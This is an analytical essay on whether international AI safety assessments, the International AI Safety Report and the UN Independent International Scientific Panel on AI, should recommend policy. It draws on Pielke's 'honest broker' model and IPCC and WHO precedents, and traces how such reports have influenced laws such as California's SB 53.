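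Tucker and colleagues argue that an assessment's independence also depends on whose evidence it admits and how its authors take the source of that evidence into account. Both teams could at least label each main finding to show whether the evidence came from the developer, from someone the developer paid or gave special access, or from researchers with no such connection. An official who read that a model's safeguards had stopped nearly all attacks would then know immediately whether the company selling the model had run the test.

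## Whether an assessment should recommend policy

Ministers who trust an assessment's authors and evidence may still not know what to do about the findings. At the launch of the UN Panel's July report, Gabriel Elizondo of Al Jazeera asked why the members had not recommended an international body to examine new AI models before release. According to the United Nations transcript, Bengio replied that making recommendations was not their role. Ressa admitted that this might sound like a cop-out, but said the omission was deliberate.

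Like the IPCC, both series follow the rule that an assessment should be policy-relevant but not prescriptive. Under this rule, experts may write that testing models before release catches some dangerous abilities, but not that governments should require the tests.

### The case against recommending

Experts can estimate how dangerous a technology is, but they cannot determine from this alone how much danger a society should accept in return for the benefits. For example, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed treaty proposals that would regulate any model whose training takes more than a set number of calculations. The proposed limits range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, so the most lenient is 10,000 times the strictest. This range partly reflects disagreement about how well computing power predicts danger, but probably also disagreement about how much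 risk to tolerate.

Scholefield and colleagues also describe a disagreement about the burden of proof. Luca Righetti, a researcher on AI risk, assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous before they intervene. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to show that it is safe. If the tests are inconclusive, the company can go ahead under the first rule but not under the second. Better tests might resolve such a case, but they can't establish which rule is fairer.

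Advice also gives readers a reason to attack the evidence. Officials who oppose licences for AI developers may accept a finding about cyberattacks, but if it comes with a call for licences, they will look for faults in it. Bengio argued similarly at the launch that facts become distorted when people mix them with preferences, and that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work. Ressa said that leaving out recommendations made the report usable in "Washington and Beijing and Manila".

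The American case supports this argument only in part. The United States accused the Panel of overreach even though the Panel could only describe research, so a list of demands would have strengthened the accusation. But the United States also declined to back the 2026 Safety Report, which makes no recommendations, so staying out of policy does not guarantee support.

Finally, experts may not know which policies work, so recommending one over another would often be a guess. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counts over 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to codes of ethics, and describes the evidence on how well they work in practice as thin.

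### The case for recommending

If governments do nothing, companies continue to release models under their own rules. An assessment that describes a danger without recommending a response may therefore favour inaction, especially when conclusive evidence is likely to arrive too late. Ministers will still get policy advice, but much of it will come from companies that can afford lobbyists.

The experts may also be the only people able to give good advice, because few governments can assess the most capable models themselves. A small ministry with no AI specialists can't easily turn a list of 40 instruments into a plan. Someone who has spent years testing AI models could at least tell it what to ask a supplier first.

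At the July launch, an AFP reporter cited climate change as a reason for making recommendations. She said that 30 years ago the IPCC had mostly described the science, that this had not worked, and that many of its experts had since told governments what to do. But IPCC reports still do not prescribe policy, and the scientists who recommend policies speak for themselves. Bengio said that he, Ressa and many of their colleagues are likewise active in policy debates outside the Panel.

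The World Health Organization's treatment guidelines offer a better precedent because they rate the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of each recommendation. Its experts can therefore strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence, without overstating that evidence, if patients would otherwise probably die. However, doctors and patients usually share the aim of keeping the patient alive and well. Governments have no such shared aim for AI, as some mainly want to lead its development and others to limit its risks or gain access to it.

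### Pielke's honest broker

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the American political scientist Roger Pielke describes several roles scientists can take when dealing with decision-makers, including one between summarising the facts and choosing a policy. Suppose a minister is considering whether hospitals may use chatbots. A science arbiter answers her factual questions, such as how often the chatbot gives wrong advice. An issue advocate argues for one decision, such as a ban. An honest broker sets out the choices, perhaps a ban, a licence or use for paperwork only, explains the likely consequences of each, and leaves the decision to her.

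Pielke argues that the right role for experts depends on the situation. When a tornado approaches a building, everyone inside wants to survive, so they only need to know where it is heading, and a science arbiter can tell them. When people disagree about aims, or the facts are very uncertain, information alone will not settle what to do. Experts then have to choose between openly advocating a policy and setting out the options. In AI policy, people disagree about aims and the facts are very uncertain, so on Pielke's reasoning governments need more than a summary of findings, though this does not mean that assessors should pick a policy for them.

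He also warns against stealth issue advocacy, in which experts present their preferred policy as though the science required it. This is worse than open advocacy because readers cannot tell the evidence from the experts' preferences.

### How the Safety Report avoids ranking policies

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) mostly act as science arbiters. Their chapter on risk management lists methods such as audits, benchmarks, red lines and staged releases in alphabetical order, rather than ranking them by how well they work.

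Bengio and colleagues do assess individual methods. They credit red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers to find a system's weaknesses, with adapting to the system being tested, which a fixed benchmark cannot do. They also warn that finding nothing does not show that the risk is low, since testers with little access or money often miss bugs. They note that red lines, meaning limits that no developer may cross, are hard to agree on and enforce. They also report that there is no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model, which informs ministers of the problem without telling them to pass a law.

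The alphabetical lists are neutral, but they are little help to a minister who can afford only one new programme, because they don't show whether audits or red-teaming would catch more of the dangerous models for the same money. Comparing the two would not break the rule, because how well a measure works is a question of fact. Bengio and colleagues already make one such comparison when they write that several layers of safeguards protect better than one. They may lack the evidence for many others, since they describe managing general-purpose AI risks as a young field. Where evidence exists, they could compare more measures and include costs, which would bring them closer to Pielke's honest broker.

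Governments agreed in Paris in 2015 to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C, so the IPCC could calculate that emissions would have to fall by about 43% between 2019 and 2030 to meet that goal. The IPCC could report this without recommending a policy because governments had already chosen the goal. Governments have not agreed on an acceptable chance of an AI catastrophe, so nobody can calculate what they would have to do to stay below it.

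### Where the UN Panel goes further

Several passages in the July report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI read like advice. The table separates what the members' evidence supports from what their wording adds.

| Passage | What the evidence supports | What the wording adds |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI "demands action" | Existing oversight does not suit systems that act on their own | The danger is worth the cost of acting now |
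| The "most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating the design of systems | Design choices affect how persuasive and harmful AI is | This change matters more than any other, and regulation is the right response |
| "Legal incentives are needed" for companies to develop safer systems | Chatbots have given harmful responses to vulnerable users | Law is a better remedy than the alternatives |
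| A UN platform is "one promising option" for dialogue between developers, states and scientists | Existing forums are partial and irregular | Little, as other options remain open |

The claim about the "most urgent" shift goes furthest beyond its evidence. At the launch, Ressa called it the strongest directional claim in the report. The members cite research in which further training increased a model's persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changes to its instructions increased it by up to 27%. They also report that small open-source models can match the persuasiveness of leading ones. This is good reason to think that governments will miss much of the problem if they only police individual posts. But the members do not compare this problem with biological misuse or child abuse, so they cannot know that it is the most urgent. They also do not discuss the harm that regulating persuasive systems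 could do, such as restricting legitimate political campaigning.

The passage on a UN platform is worded more carefully, but a UN body has an obvious interest in that option. The members also assume that the UN is the leading global forum for such risks. An honest broker would have compared the UN with the OECD and the network of AI safety institutes on membership, speed and cost.

The members also write that most of the instruments governments need already exist and that the open question is how to apply them. This is hard to reconcile with their own finding that there is only limited evidence that those instruments work.

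The members could have kept to their rule by rewriting the sentence on agents as a finding:

"Tests of single agents cannot detect the risks that arise when agents interact, and nobody has turned human oversight of agents into a requirement that inspectors can measure. Researchers do not know how often these gaps will lead to serious harm."

An honest broker would add options and their costs:

"Governments could require a person to approve an agent's riskier actions in hospitals and power grids. This would prevent some errors, but it would slow the work, and reviewers might approve actions without checking them. Requiring only incident reports would be less of a burden but would help only after something had gone wrong. Waiting for better evidence would add little burden now but would leave the current gaps in safeguards."

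A recommendation would choose one of these options:

"Governments should require a person to approve an agent's riskier actions in hospitals and power grids, because preventing a rare disaster is worth the delay and expense."

The staff time needed depends heavily on how many actions are checked. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each check lasts a minute, a hospital would need almost 17 hours of staff time a day to check them all, but only 50 minutes to check the riskiest 5%. A reader with better figures can dispute these. To accept the recommendation, the reader must also agree that the added safety is worth the staff time, and a hospital with a long waiting list might reasonably disagree. The original sentence sounds as urgent as a recommendation but doesn't name the action or the staff time it would take, so it is harder to use or to challenge than any of these versions.

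### The High-level Advisory Body

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI was free to recommend policy. Its 39 members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society. In *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in September 2024, they proposed:

- an international scientific panel on AI
- a policy dialogue, to meet twice a year
- an exchange for AI standards
- a network to help countries develop their skills
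- a global fund for AI
- a global framework for AI data
- an AI office in the UN Secretariat.

Governments created the panel and the dialogue, though the dialogue meets only once a year. The fund, which would need large contributions, has made less progress. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI still described it as a proposal by the Secretary-General.

The Advisory Body's members mostly recommended institutions, data and money, which governments can support even if they disagree about regulation. They did not recommend an international agency with powers of inspection and enforcement, though they thought governments might need one if the risks became more serious. So even experts who were free to give advice left the most disputed choices to governments.

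Their work supports having one body provide evidence and another provide advice. Bengio defended such a separation at the July launch, saying that the Panel supplies the science and the Global Dialogue has the political mandate. But the Dialogue is not a substitute for the Advisory Body, because it brings governments together to discuss their priorities and does not produce expert advice. A small ministry may still have nobody independent to ask which option would suit it.

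### Statements at launches

At a launch, officials and chairs often give policy advice that the assessment itself may not include. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Guterres drew a "single lesson" of his own, that people and their governments will lose influence over where AI leads if it keeps advancing without common rules. He then told governments not to wait and, out of respect for the Panel's independence, left the co-chairs to present the findings. The Panel's evidence on the concentration of AI supports part of his lesson. His advice also depends on early rules doing more good than harm, a question the Panel had left open.

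The co-chairs are in a harder position because they speak both for the Panel and for themselves. In the United Nations press release, which identifies both as co-chairs, Ressa says the risks are "too high", a judgment that depends on how much risk people should accept. Bengio's statement that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm is closer to a finding.

At the press conference, Ressa suggested taking the matter to the public if governments failed to act, and said she was not speaking as a Panel chair. She did not add this disclaimer when she said that governments needed courage. When asked how to improve the evidence for policymakers, Bengio remarked that he was being asked for a recommendation, then said that research outside the leading companies needed more investment.

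He had been more careful in February. Speaking as a researcher and not as chair of the Safety Report, he told Transformer that an international agreement was in countries' rational interest, as it had been with nuclear risks. Separating the two roles is honest, but other people can easily drop the distinction when they repeat the remark. The chairs could make it clearer by publishing their own proposals separately, some weeks after a report's launch.

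### Citation and effect

When an assessment omits policy recommendations, people who want a particular policy can add their own. Scholefield and colleagues cite the 2025 Safety Report on loss of control, then propose a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes could pause the development of dangerous models. Their abstract says that leading experts think AI could lead to humanity's "marginalisation or extinction". They don't mention until the introduction that experts disagree about how likely or how near this is, so someone who reads just the abstract gets a claim with the Safety Report's authority but misses the report's main qualification.

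The clearest route from the Safety Report to a law ran through California. In June 2025 a working group convened by the state's governor cited the 2025 edition in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which set out principles for legislation. That September the state adopted SB 53, which refers to the group's work and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The Safety Report thus reached legislators through a body that did give policy advice. The ideas may have spread through people as much as through the text, since Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, the lead writers of the California report, also helped write the 2026 Safety Report.

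Bengio also chaired one of the groups that drafted the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, completed in 2025, and Daniel Privitera, a lead writer of the 2025 Safety Report, was a vice-chair. The 2026 edition of the report then cited the code as an example of how companies can assign responsibility for risks. Similar ideas in the two documents therefore do not show which influenced the other.

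Dates can rule out some claims of influence. The EU's AI Act is dated 13 June 2024, a few weeks after the interim Safety Report, but legislators had settled its main provisions before the report came out. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023, before any edition of the Safety Report existed, so it cannot have started that practice, though it may have helped it spread. The Advisory Body's influence is also hard to measure, because it published its final report three days before governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, which they had been negotiating for months. Its interim report of December 2023 had more time to affect the compact.

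Governments have also acted independently of the assessments. The first full Safety Report was ready for the Paris summit of February 2025, but the summit's declaration dealt mainly with inclusion and sustainability. The United States did not sign it. The UK, which helps run the report series, also refused, partly because it thought the text did not address national security enough. At the July 2026 launch, Elizondo said that the US government had taken away two advanced AI models, Mythos and Fable 5, and had reinstated them the night before. Neither he nor the co-chairs connected these decisions with an international assessment.

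Lawyers at the firm Covington, writing on its blog Inside Privacy, expect the evidence in the 2026 edition to become a reference point for new regulation. They also recommend the edition to companies' legal and product teams, which suggests it could have an effect even without new regulation. Once a widely available assessment has described a risk, a company that ignores it will find it harder to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

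To show that an assessment changed a policy, researchers could compare drafts of a law written before and after an edition came out, and ask the officials who wrote them why they made each change. If a measure appeared only in the later drafts and officials gave a particular finding as the reason, the assessment probably influenced the law. If the measure was already in the earlier drafts, officials may have cited the assessment only to support a decision they had made before it came out.
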